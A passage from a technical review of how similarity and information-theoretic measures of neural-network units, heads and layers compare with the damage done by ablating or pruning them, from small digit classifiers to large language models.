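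The starting weights affected which kind of unit developed. Casper and colleagues trained AlexNets, an older type of image classifier, that differed only in width and in the variance of their initial random weights. With one initialisation, wider networks became much more resistant to random removal of units, while correlations between units rose only slightly. With another, correlations rose much more and resistance less. Test accuracy did not fall as width increased in either case. In small networks with 10,000 inputs, however, the two measures moved in the same direction. The smallest initial weights gave the most linear redundancy, and large ones gave far fewer prunable units.

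Among networks that memorised random labels, wider ones also had more prunable and linearly redundant units. Having many such units therefore does not show that a network has learned anything that generalises.

### Similar responses and similar effects

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared similarity and effect unit by unit. They call a measure "upstream" if it depends on how inputs affect the units, and "downstream" if it depends on how the units affect the output. In the table, hᵢ and hⱼ are the activities of two units, x is the input, y is the list of output scores and L is the loss.

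| Measure | Family | Quantity averaged over inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | upstream | (hᵢ − mean of hᵢ)(hⱼ − mean of hⱼ) |
| Input sensitivity | upstream | (∂hᵢ/∂x) · (∂hⱼ/∂x) |
| Output sensitivity | downstream | (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ) |
| Loss Hessian | downstream | ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ |

Each similarity Sᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the average. Dividing it by √(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ) gives a normalised version, which for covariance is the absolute value of the correlation. Including the normalised versions, there are eight measures.

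The Hessian measure is closely related to the interaction effect. If the loss is roughly quadratic over the range of an ablation, zeroing two units on one input gives an interaction effect of about hᵢhⱼ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ. But taking the absolute value discards the sign, and the sign could indicate that one unit is a backup for the other.

Output sensitivity has the same weakness. Its normalised version, applied to the scores in the four constructed circuits before the circuits take the sign, is 1 for the parallel backup and 0 for the unused copy, which improves on correlation. But it is also 1 for the opposed weights, because it ignores signs, and 0 for the dormant backup, because it measures only the effect of small changes.

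Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, under 30 settings of *regularisation*, the constraints that researchers add to training to limit overfitting. They discarded 21 networks with test accuracy below 80%. In each layer of the other 249, they used each of the eight measures to sort the units into clusters. They chose the clusters that maximised

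Q = Σ (w − a²), summed over clusters,

where w is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between units inside the cluster, and a is the share that involves the cluster's units at all, counting each pair half towards each unit. The a² term is the within-cluster similarity expected by chance. Finding the best clusters exactly is impractical, so they started from an approximate division and improved it by repeatedly reassigning single units at random. Most layers ended up with two to six clusters.

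Lange and colleagues found little agreement between the clusters from upstream measures and those from downstream measures, although they had expected all the measures to give similar clusters. Measures within each family usually agreed with one another. Units that responded to the same inputs generally did not affect the output in the same way.

The same comparison on 500 untrained networks indicates that agreement among the upstream measures arose only with training, whereas much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already there. The split between the families was also present before training, and training reduced it slightly. When regularisation was weak, even the upstream measures hardly agreed with one another. Under a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights, the two families agreed moderately, but only for the unnormalised downstream measures.

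*Dropout*, which silences random units during training, raised Q more than either of the two weight penalties did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had predicted that it would instead weaken the clusters by spreading functions over many units. The number of clusters barely changed, so they attribute the increase to units within a cluster becoming near-copies of one another. They suggest that a copy may supply similar information to the next layer when a unit drops out. Dropout does reward backups directly, because the network has to give the right answer with units missing. But Lange and colleagues did not ablate the copies after training, so their experiment shows that dropout produces similar units but doesn't show that those units back one another up.

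### Attention heads across training runs

Similar attention heads can also appear in different copies of a model. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 types of small language model from different random starting weights, 50 times each for most types and five times each for the two largest. For each head in one copy, they found the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy. They compared heads by the *cosine similarity* of their attention patterns, which is 1 when one list of numbers is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when the two are at right angles. A head's *stability* is its average similarity to its best matches.

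Heads in the middle layers were the least stable and the least similar to other heads in their own layer. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth.

Bali and colleagues then zero-ablated each head and measured the change in *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing among. Within each layer, the correlation between a head's stability and the damage from ablating it was small and noisy. It tended to become more negative with depth, so in later layers unstable heads were somewhat more important than stable ones.

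Stability measures a head's similarity to heads in other networks, but a backup for that head has to be in the same network. A head that appears in every training run may still have no substitute in any of them. Similarity to other heads in the same layer would test redundancy more directly, but Bali and colleagues compared the damage from ablation only with stability.

Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream was consistently more similar across training runs than the heads were. Different sets of heads may be adding up to much the same total. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because they measured the heads by cosine similarity and the residual stream by CKA.

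### Removing similar layers

Pruning is the most direct test. Many methods for shrinking language models remove the layers whose activity is most like that of their neighbours, and pass each removed layer's input straight to the next layer.

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) removed blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers from seven language models. In six of them, removing blocks with higher CKA tended to do less damage, with rank correlations between −0.44 and −0.81. In Amber-7B the correlations were +0.18, +0.01 and −0.07. The table gives perplexity after removing three layers, for the blocks with the highest and lowest CKA.

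| Model | Intact | Most similar block removed | Least similar block removed | Rank correlation of CKA with perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 34.7 | 80.0 | 1,486.3 | −0.70 |
| Pythia-1B | 30.4 | 106.1 | 156.5 | −0.68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 26.1 | 69.3 | 1,813.6 | −0.58 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 22.0 | 38.9 | 324.0 | −0.53 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 19.3 | 34.7 | 4,858.9 | −0.64 |
| OLMo-1B | 24.4 | 124.0 | 1,866.0 | −0.70 |
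| Amber-7B | 11.0 | 32.1 | 25.7 | +0.01 |

In the first six models, CKA works well for avoiding disastrous block removals. But removing even the most similar blocks multiplied perplexity by between 1.8 and 5.1, so they were not redundant in the sense of being removable without harm.

Some of the correlation may come from depth. In the Pythia models, the least similar blocks were in the early layers in 13 of 15 cases, and removing early layers is often catastrophic. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, scored each layer by the cosine similarity between its input and its output, and measured the accuracy lost on ten datasets when they removed it. They left out the first two and last two layers because those are obviously important. Among the remaining layers, those that changed their input more tended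 to matter more, but the correlations were weaker, at 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo.

Hinostroza and colleagues also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact agreement is a demanding test with 28 layers to rank, but random ranks would be wrong only slightly more often, 96.4% of the time. Errors that they considered substantial occurred in 53.6% of cases.

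The gap between the measures can be very large for a single layer. Layer 16 of OLMo barely changes its input, but removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets. The damage also varies by task, and cosine similarity largely fails to reflect this variation. Removing layer 14 of the same model cut accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by 1% on a set of programming problems.

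Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, which averaged 70.0% accuracy on eight tests before pruning. Average accuracy fell to 59.5% when they chose what to remove by cosine similarity, but only to 67.5% when they chose by the accuracy lost on each task's own training data. Measuring accuracy took an average of 4.6 hours, compared with less than nine minutes for cosine similarity. The accuracy-based method was also sensitive to the data, and average accuracy fell to 50.2% when they chose layers using only general web text.

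The choice of similarity measure also matters. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) describes a method that merges similar layers instead of deleting them. When the method halved the number of layers in Qwen2.5-7B, grouping layers by cosine similarity gave a score of 35.01 and grouping them by CKA gave 48.92 (lower is better). The study also reports that, among layer pairs with a CKA of at least 0.8, there are 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones. These ratios are less striking given that a 36-layer model has 17 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones overall. Still, if so many pairs count as similar, the threshold gives little guidance on which layers to remove.

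Some researchers also use CKA to check whether pruning has damaged a network, but a high value is weak evidence that it hasn't. *The Triangle of Similarity* (2026) found that image models often kept a CKA above 0.8 with their original versions after losing 40% of their weights, while their accuracy fell more steeply than CKA. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) found that after language models lost half their layers, the remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original models, although performance on the test questions had collapsed.

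Two similarity measures can give different results for the same damaged network. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a network with 70% of its neurons pruned had a cosine similarity of 0.703 with the original but a CKA of only 0.500. Cosine similarity includes the average activity, which CKA subtracts. In this network, the average direction of activity partly survived, while the main variations around it collapsed.

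### Why similar units can be essential and dissimilar units expendable

The last layer before the output is the easiest place to see what similarity does predict. If a unit has outgoing weight θ and activity u, mean ablation changes the output by an average squared amount of

θ² var(u).

The unit's similarity to others appears nowhere in this expression. It matters only if someone also adjusts the other units' weights to make up for the loss. If the other units can predict a share R² of the unit's variance by a weighted sum, the best adjustment reduces the change to

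θ² var(u)(1 − R²).

Suppose one unit has a weight of 2 and a variance of 1, and the other units in its layer predict it with an R² of 0.99. Removing it increases the error by 4, or by 0.04 if the other weights are recalculated. A second unit has the same variance but a weight of 0.1, and nothing else in the layer predicts it. Removing it increases the error by 0.01. Without recalculating the weights, pruning the more predictable unit would therefore do 400 times as much damage as pruning the unpredictable one.

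The damage from removing an attention head can also depend more on the size of its output than on how unique that output is. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives an approximation in which, under idealised conditions, the damage is proportional to the average squared size of the head's output. Under this approximation, removing a head with a tiny output does little damage even if it resembles no other head. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tests choosing which heads to remove by the average size of their outputs. Size alone doesn't determine the damage, because later layers may make little use of a large output or amplify a small one.

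A layer's output is its input plus whatever the layer adds, so the two are similar whenever the addition is small. Such a layer can still be essential, mainly because later layers can amplify what it adds. Hinostroza and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, they can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly but whose accuracy falls to zero when the layer that changes its input least is removed. That layer's change can be arbitrarily small. Later layers amplify it, while the other layers make large changes in directions that don't affect the answer.

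High similarity between neighbouring layers is therefore not evidence that they compute the same thing. Two layers that make small but completely different additions to the residual stream will have very similar activity, because both carry forward nearly the same stream. Comparing the additions is more informative. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for Qwen3-8B and found that the outer layers tend to reinforce directions already in the residual stream, while the middle layers add new directions or suppress existing ones.

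Kim and Lim measure instead how much one layer's addition depends on another's. If g_j(h) is what layer j adds when it receives h, then the dependence of layer j on an earlier layer i is

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h).

They divide the size of this difference by the size of what layer j actually adds. Layers with similar activity tended to depend less on each other, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.66 across the seven models. In Amber-7B, where CKA failed, dependence still correlated moderately with damage (rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.57). But a large difference doesn't show whether layer j needs what layer i provides or is a dormant backup that adds something only when layer i is missing.

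Replacing one unit with another also tests whether the two do the same job. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports this test on five pairs of similar layers in GPT-2 Medium. The heads were swapped one at a time, 16 per pair, and each of the 80 swaps changed the predictions by a KL divergence of less than 0.005. The heads may be interchangeable, but the changes would also be small if no single head in those layers had much effect, whatever replaced it. Ablating the same heads would distinguish the two explanations.

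Retraining can also make up for removed parts, much as recalculating the weights does in the last layer. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned models for up to ten passes through the data and rescaled accuracy so that 0 was chance and 100 was perfect. With a quarter of the layers removed, models pruned by accuracy recovered to 60.5 and models pruned by cosine similarity to 59.6, and even random removal was competitive. With half removed, the scores were 42.2 for pruning by accuracy, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for random removal. The remaining layers could evidently learn to do much of what the removed layers had done, whereas backup layers would have done it without retraining.

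## Small trained networks: information compared with ablation

Unlike similarity measures, information measures take the task into account by including a target, such as the correct label, so they might predict more accurately which units a network can lose. Researchers have tested this on networks small enough that they could remove many combinations of neurons.

### Information in single neurons

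In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained networks to classify handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. The networks for digits and clothing had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, and those for photographs had four, with 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. They trained 50 networks per setting from different starting weights, or 35 for the photographs.

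They then recorded whether each neuron was on or off for every image, and gave it three scores. Its entropy shows how much it varies, and its mutual information with the class shows how much it reveals about the class. Its *selectivity* shows how far its response to one class departs from its usual response:

selectivity = max over classes y of KL(P(T|y)‖P(T)),

where T is the neuron's state, P(T) is how often it is on or off overall, and P(T|y) is how often it is on or off for class y. The table gives the three scores, in bits, for imaginary neurons in a network that classifies ten equally common digits.

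| Neuron | Entropy | Mutual information | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On only for the digit 7 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 3.32 |
| On for all even digits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On for a random half of the images | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron is the most important if judged by selectivity, but the second is if judged by mutual information. Amjad and colleagues tested which scores reflect a neuron's effect by zero-ablating neurons cumulatively, starting from either the lowest or the highest score, and comparing the results with removal in random order. They removed neurons cumulatively because removing just one from such wide networks often changes almost nothing. If a score measures importance, removing the lowest-scoring neurons should do less damage than removing random ones.

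But when they ranked the neurons in both hidden layers of the digit networks together by mutual information, removing the least informative neurons did more damage than removing random ones. The difference was slight in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and much greater in those trained with dropout. Morcos and colleagues had reported a similar pattern in 2018 and concluded that neither selectivity nor mutual information indicates how much a neuron matters.

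Ranking neurons one layer at a time reversed the result. In layers of ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative, removing the most informative neurons generally did more damage than removing neurons at random, and removing the least informative did less.

Both results can be true because the most informative neurons are concentrated in later layers, where removing a neuron lowers accuracy less. Suppose two neurons in the first layer carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits about the class, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 10 and 20 points. Two neurons in the second layer carry 0.5 and 0.6 bits, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more informative neuron lowers accuracy more, but across all four neurons the correlation between information and accuracy loss is −0.77, an example of Simpson's paradox.

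The paradox was strongest in the dropout networks because most of their first-layer neurons carried less information than any second-layer neuron. Ablating the least informative neurons first therefore removed most of the first layer before any of the second. Individual first-layer neurons carry little information about the class, but the second layer builds its class-specific responses from them.

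Even within a layer, the relation between information and damage doesn't always hold. It was very weak in networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. It was also unclear in networks trained with both dropout and batch normalisation, a method that rescales activity during training. Those networks tolerated random removal better, and choosing which neurons to remove by their scores made little difference.

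### Redundancy inferred from the removal curves

Amjad and colleagues used the same curves to infer redundancy and synergy. In the second layer of the digit networks, removing neurons in ranked order did about as much damage as removing them in random order, even though the neurons were individually informative, and the researchers attributed this to redundancy. The first layer of the photograph networks also showed little difference between the two orders, but the neurons' outputs varied a lot and individually carried little information about the class, which the researchers attributed to synergy.

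Both inferences are plausible, but the curves don't establish them. Ranked and random removal will also give similar curves if all the neurons contribute about equally. The network can then lose many neurons without changing its answers because the correct class scored well above the others, even if no neuron compensates for the loss of another.

Their other argument for redundancy in later layers is stronger. Single neurons carried more information about the class in later layers, but a whole layer can't carry more than the layer it is computed from. In layers of equal width, the sum of the neurons' individual information therefore grows relative to the layer's total. Gutknecht and colleagues define this ratio as the average degree of redundancy. Strictly, the argument applies to the neurons' exact activity, because the on/off pattern of one layer doesn't determine the on/off pattern of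 the next. It also concerns only what an observer could learn from the neurons, so it would hold even if the output used a single neuron from each redundant group.

The study's best evidence of backups comes from the 500-neuron fourth hidden layer of the photograph networks. The researchers had to remove roughly the 250 highest-scoring neurons before the networks lost all ability to classify, but when they removed low-scoring neurons first, the last 100 were enough for full accuracy. The neurons ranked from about 101 to 250 therefore seem unnecessary while the top 100 are present, but can still classify some images when the top 100 are gone. This is a positive interaction effect between the two groups, though it doesn't identify which neurons in one group substitute for which in the other. Because the effect is measured in accuracy, part of it may again come from the right class's lead.

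The third hidden layer had only about 70 active neurons. Removing them disabled the networks completely, while removing all the other neurons had a negligible effect because they were inactive.

Amjad and colleagues acknowledge that scoring neurons one at a time can't show how they combine. Two neurons with identical activity both receive a high score, while two neurons that reveal the class only through their XOR both receive zero. They call the identical neurons redundant because one can replace the other if someone adjusts the outgoing weights. A backup would not need that adjustment. For future work, they recommend partial information decomposition and suggest giving little importance to neurons that carry only redundant information. This would be sensible for compressing a network, but it would also give little importance to the network's backups.

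### Information flow through connections

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues measure a neuron's information about a message M with F, which they call *M-information flow*. Despite their counterexamples, they wanted to know whether the weighted version of F predicts the effect of removing single connections in trained networks.

Venkatesh and colleagues measured two flows in each network, one about the correct label and one about an attribute that the network should ideally ignore, such as a person's sex. They estimated information by training a classifier to read the label or attribute from the neurons' activity. If the two possible values are equally common and the classifier is right a share a of the time, the activity must contain at least

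1 − H(a) bits, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a).

A classifier that is right 90% of the time, for example, shows that at least 0.53 bits are present.

The smallest networks had three inputs and three hidden neurons. The researchers trained 100 of them, from different starting weights, on artificial data in which two of the three inputs gave information about the label for only one of two groups. They trained further networks on US census records to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, with sex as the attribute to ignore. They skewed the sample so that two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes. The largest networks had five hidden layers of six neurons and distinguished the digits 4 and 9 from 5 and 8, with whether the digit was odd or even as the attribute to ignore.

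They removed each connection in turn and measured the drop in accuracy and in bias, meaning how much the output reveals about the attribute. The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and these drops, listed from the first layer of connections analysed to the last. A positive value means that removing connections with more flow tended to cause larger drops.

| Networks | Flow about the label, drop in accuracy | Flow about the attribute, drop in bias |
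|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 3 hidden neurons | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Census, 3 hidden neurons | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census, 6 hidden neurons | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
| Digits, 30 hidden neurons | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

Flow was a useful guide to damage in the early layers of the small networks. It accounted for up to 59% of the variation in damage in the census networks, but never more than 4% in the digit networks, where the correlations turned slightly negative in the last layers. Several of these tiny correlations are statistically significant only because each covers more than a thousand connections. The researchers pooled the connections of all 100 networks, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between networks rather than between connections in the same network.

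Redundancy could explain some of the failures. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the weak correlations in the final layer to the output format. Two output neurons represent the two possible answers, so both provide the same information, and removing one connection disturbs only one of them. For the digit networks, they suggest that a single connection in a network of that size is unlikely to matter much. Their measure also counts all the information a neuron carries, even if other neurons carry it too, so a neuron with a perfect backup will have a large flow, but removing it will cause no damage.

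The researchers also tested whether flows can guide useful edits to a network. In the networks trained on artificial data, they gradually weakened the connections with the most flow about the attribute relative to flow about the label. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, and accuracy fell by about 2. In the small census networks, weakening neurons or connections chosen this way gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than weakening the same number chosen at random. In the larger census networks, bias rose again when the weights were pushed past zero and changed sign. Flow is the same for a weight and its negative, so it doesn't predict this reversal.

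On the artificial data, weakening the connections most responsible for accuracy left accuracy level at first but increased bias. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that more biased neurons compensated for the weakened ones. If so, the network contained imperfect backups that maintained accuracy but increased bias. They didn't then remove the supposed backups to see whether accuracy collapsed. In the small census networks, by contrast, accuracy fell quickly and bias rose only modestly.

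### When information is spread over many neurons

Another comparison suggests that the relation between information and damage from ablation weakens as a network spreads information more widely. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) studied two digit classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. One was an ordinary network, and they assembled the other from ten separately trained parts, each using two hidden neurons to recognise a single digit, so they knew in advance where the relevant information was.

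Hintze and Adami's measure, *relay information*, is the information that the input, the output and a set of hidden neurons all share. They compared it with the damage from zero-ablating the set. Relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the assembled network and at least 45% in the ordinary one, though ablating a larger set is expected to do more damage in any case. In the ordinary network, many neurons relayed information but were not individually essential, which Hintze and Adami interpret as redundancy.

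They calculate each set's relay information given the state of all the neurons outside it, because a neuron that copies a working neuron would otherwise seem to relay information even if the output doesn't depend on it. But if a neuron outside the set is an exact copy of one inside, its state already reveals everything the inside neuron could add. The correction therefore removes the working neuron's contribution along with the copy's, and it can't show which of the two the output depends on.

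Redundancy also complicates their search for the most informative sets, which repeatedly discards the neuron whose removal loses the least information. The search needs at most 210 steps for 20 neurons, compared with more than a million for an exhaustive search, and fewer than 0.9% of all sets carried more information than the ones it selected. But if three neurons together carry the message and two others together also carry it, none of the five seems to matter while the rest are present. The search may then discard a neuron from either group and treat the other group as essential.

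### Removing neurons in order of synergy

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2024) applied partial information decomposition (PID) to trained networks and then removed neurons. The networks had two binary inputs and two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons. One task, COPY, was to reproduce the first input and ignore the second. This differs from the PID example called COPY, whose target is a pair of coin flips. The other task was XOR, which requires both inputs. The researchers trained ten networks for each setting, silencing a random 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of neurons at each training step.

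They decomposed the information that each pair of neurons in a layer carried about the activity of the whole next layer, divided each part by the pair's total information, and averaged the results over all pairs. For both tasks, more dropout led to a higher share of redundant information in the hidden layers.

After training, neurons were removed from each layer in order of their average synergy with the other neurons. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than starting with the least synergistic, especially for XOR. Dropout made the networks more tolerant of neuron removal. COPY networks trained with dropout kept working until more than half of their neurons were gone, even when the most synergistic were removed first, but XOR networks remained sensitive to it.

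Proca and colleagues conclude that performance relies on synergistic neurons. How much this means depends on their definition of synergy. For their main results they used minimum mutual information, which gives

Syn = I(A,B:T) − max[I(A:T), I(B:T)].

The right-hand side is the smaller of two quantities, the information that A adds to B and the information that B adds to A. A pair therefore scores highly whenever each neuron contributes information that the other lacks, even if each contribution can be read from one neuron alone. If A and B show two independent fair coin flips and the target is both results, this definition gives 1 bit of synergy. It gives zero for two exact copies and for any pair that includes a neuron that never fires.

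Removing the least synergistic neurons first therefore removes idle neurons and duplicates first, which should do no more harm than removing neurons that carry distinct information. The lesion results show that neurons with distinct information matter more, but not that synergy in the strict sense is the reason.

Minimum mutual information also tends to assign high redundancy. Proca and colleagues obtained consistent results when they repeated their analysis with I_min, but the two definitions share a weakness. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) gives an example in which both sources should have some unique information, but both definitions assign them none. Agreement between these definitions therefore supports the results less than agreement with a definition that assigns unique information in such cases.

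Using the next layer as the target is better than using the label because the scores then depend on the weights between the layers, but they still don't separate backups from unused copies. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) distinguishes *source redundancy*, which comes from correlations between the sources, from *mechanistic redundancy*, which comes from how the target depends on them. Proca and colleagues' score combines the two. Two copies have full source redundancy about the next layer whether that layer uses one of them or both.

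The size of the task also matters. It has only four possible inputs, so a whole layer can carry at most 2 bits, and some duplication among ten neurons is almost unavoidable. Proca and colleagues first released the study in 2022. The version published in 2024 addresses some other doubts by adding networks with twice as many neurons and four other ways of sorting activity into bins, with similar results.

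Still, the COPY networks with dropout kept working after losing the most synergistic half of each layer, which is direct evidence of spare capacity. Losing the least synergistic half should do no more damage, while losing both halves would leave no neurons to carry the input. If both predictions hold, each half can substitute for the other. This argument doesn't use redundancy scores for individual pairs, and the experiment doesn't show whether those scores would have identified the neurons responsible.

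### Choosing groups by O-information

Larger groups can contain synergy or redundancy that pairs don't reveal. In *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) therefore used O-information, which measures the balance between redundancy and synergy. They trained 20 networks, each with three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons, to classify digits. In each layer, they looked for the groups of neurons that, together with the label, had the lowest O-information (most synergistic) and the highest (most redundant). They searched all groups of six, then enlarged the best ones one neuron at a time.

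Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last. Clauw and colleagues note that this seems to contradict Amjad and colleagues, who inferred more redundancy in later layers, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study's treatment of neurons one at a time. But Gutknecht and colleagues also found that redundancy kept rising in the last layer of their digit networks, and Proca and colleagues found that it increased from layer to layer in networks trained with dropout.

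The disagreement may come more from what O-information measures. If three neurons all copy the same coin flip and the label is unrelated to it, the O-information of the three neurons and the label is +1 bit, although none of the neurons carries any information about the label. Neighbouring pixels in an image usually have similar values, so first-layer neurons may overlap in this way without duplicating any information about the digit. Amjad and colleagues' argument concerned only information about the class. Clauw and colleagues also compared the most extreme groups in each layer, and a layer can contain both a very redundant group and a very synergistic one.

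Their method of estimating O-information would also miss the standard example of synergy, in which the XOR of two neurons gives the label. The method transforms each variable to a bell-shaped distribution and then treats all of them as jointly Gaussian, so correlations between pairs determine the result. In the XOR example, the two neurons have no correlation with the label or with each other.

Clauw and colleagues also objected to ablation as a test of importance, because it produces activity unlike any the network had in training. They instead kept the most synergistic neurons but reset their weights, then retrained the network with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy fell less than when they chose neurons at random or by individual mutual information. The two methods based on mutual information did about as well as random choice.

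The result is useful for pruning, but it shows only that the chosen neurons can learn the task, not that they could compensate for the loss of the others without retraining. Resetting the weights also discards the activity the researchers used to choose the neurons. The comparison with mutual information may partly reflect duplication, since the individually most informative neurons can all carry the same information and so perform poorly as a group.

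### No test of redundant pairs

None of these studies tests whether two neurons with high informational redundancy also back each other up, so that removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively but did not measure the information that two neurons share. Venkatesh and colleagues removed connections one at a time, or weakened several at once, but did not compare joint and separate effects. Proca and colleagues measured redundancy in pairs of neurons but chose the order of removal by synergy. Clauw and colleagues retrained the networks instead of ablating them. Hintze and Adami removed sets of neurons but reported only how well a set's relay information predicts the damage.

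The experiment would take little compute in networks this small. A network like those of Proca and colleagues has 45 pairs of neurons in each hidden layer, so testing every pair and every neuron would take 110 ablations, each on four inputs. A layer of 100 neurons, as in Amjad and colleagues' digit networks, has 4,950 pairs. As in the constructed circuits, pairs with high redundancy could have a positive, zero or negative interaction effect. Measuring how often each occurs in trained networks would show how far a redundancy score can be trusted when no ablation has been done.

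### Does dropout create redundancy?

Dropout favors networks with backups, but studies disagree about how much redundancy it produces. Lange and colleagues describe its effect on the clustering of similar units as dramatic, and Proca and colleagues found a clear increase in redundant information. Casper and colleagues found that dropout had only a modest effect on the prunable and linearly dependent units in their image classifiers.

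These results are compatible because the measures respond to different changes. Lange and colleagues' score Q measures how strongly similarity is concentrated within clusters, whereas Casper and colleagues counted how many units were unnecessary under PCA at a 5% tolerance. The table shows both measures for hypothetical layers of four units with equal variance, where Q includes only similarity between different units.

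| Correlations between the four units | Q | Linearly redundant units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 within each of two pairs, 0 between pairs | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.95 within each of two pairs, 0 between pairs | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95 between all four | 0 | 3 |

The layer with the most duplication has the lowest Q, because its units form a single group with no internal divisions. A layer of weakly related pairs has the highest Q, although PCA identifies none of its units as redundant. Dropout could therefore change Q a great deal by sorting units into distinct groups, while hardly changing the number of linearly dependent units.

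Proca and colleagues' score is redundancy as a share of the pair's total information, so it can also change when only the total changes. Suppose two neurons each carry 0.5 bits about the next layer. Their redundancy, measured by minimum mutual information, is 0.5 bits however much they carry together. That is 50% of the total if they carry 1 bit together, but 83% if they carry only 0.6 bits. Dropout could therefore raise the score just by reducing how much information the neurons carry together, without increasing their redundancy in bits.

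Casper and colleagues' emphasis on width may also hide an effect of dropout. If dropout doubled the number of prunable or linearly dependent units at every width, widening the network would still increase that number by the same factor. Casper and colleagues also used much larger, convolutional networks, whereas Lange and colleagues and Proca and colleagues studied small, fully connected ones.

Of these measurements, the lesions in Proca and colleagues' study come closest to showing that dropout creates backups. However, both dropout and their lesions set neurons to zero, so the networks might tolerate lesions better partly because training has adapted their later layers to zeros. Amjad and colleagues' results suggest that this adaptation matters. In their ReLU networks for digits and clothing, after training with dropout, setting neurons to zero did less damage than setting them to their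 average activity, and the difference was large in the second layer. After training with the weight penalty instead, using the average sometimes did less damage. Repeating Proca and colleagues' lesions with average values would show how much of the extra tolerance depends on using zeros.

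## Language models: synergy and redundancy rankings tested by ablation

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) ranked units of open language models by synergy and redundancy, then disturbed whole groups of them chosen by rank. The units were attention heads in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and experts in DeepSeek V2 Lite. Disturbing the most redundant units did the least damage, which they attribute to the robustness that redundancy provides. If they are right, a score computed from recorded activity can identify units that back each other up.

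### From head outputs to a ranking

They gave each model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing comforting dialogue. For each prompt they recorded a response of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). At every token a head produces a vector, a list of numbers o₁, o₂, …, which they reduced to its length, or *norm*:

a = √(o₁² + o₂² + …).

They then applied *integrated information decomposition* (ΦID), which extends PID to units that change over time. The sources are the norms of heads A and B at one token, and the targets are the norms of the same two heads at the next token. The quantity to be divided is

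I(Aₜ, Bₜ : Aₜ₊₁, Bₜ₊₁).

Information in two heads, A and B, may be redundant, unique to A, unique to B or synergistic at the first token, and may take any of those forms at the next, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 parts. The ranking uses only two of them: *persistent redundancy*, which is information that each head carries by itself at both tokens, and *persistent synergy*, which is information that only the two heads together carry at both tokens.

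Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues averaged each head's synergy and redundancy over all the heads it was paired with. They ranked the heads from lowest to highest on each average, then subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank. In a model with 100 heads, a head ranked 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy would score 70.

In every model family, the middle layers were the most synergistic, and the early and late layers were the most redundant. In published training snapshots of Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. The researchers compare the pattern with the human brain, where redundancy is greatest in sensory and motor regions and synergy is greatest in regions that combine information.

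### What the two scores respond to

The table applies ΦID to imaginary pairs of heads. Each head's norm is high half the time and low the other half. All values are in bits.

| Behaviour of the two heads | Information about the next token's norms | Persistent redundancy | Persistent synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always equal, and switch together with a 10% chance per token | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Each random, but whether they match changes with only a 10% chance | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
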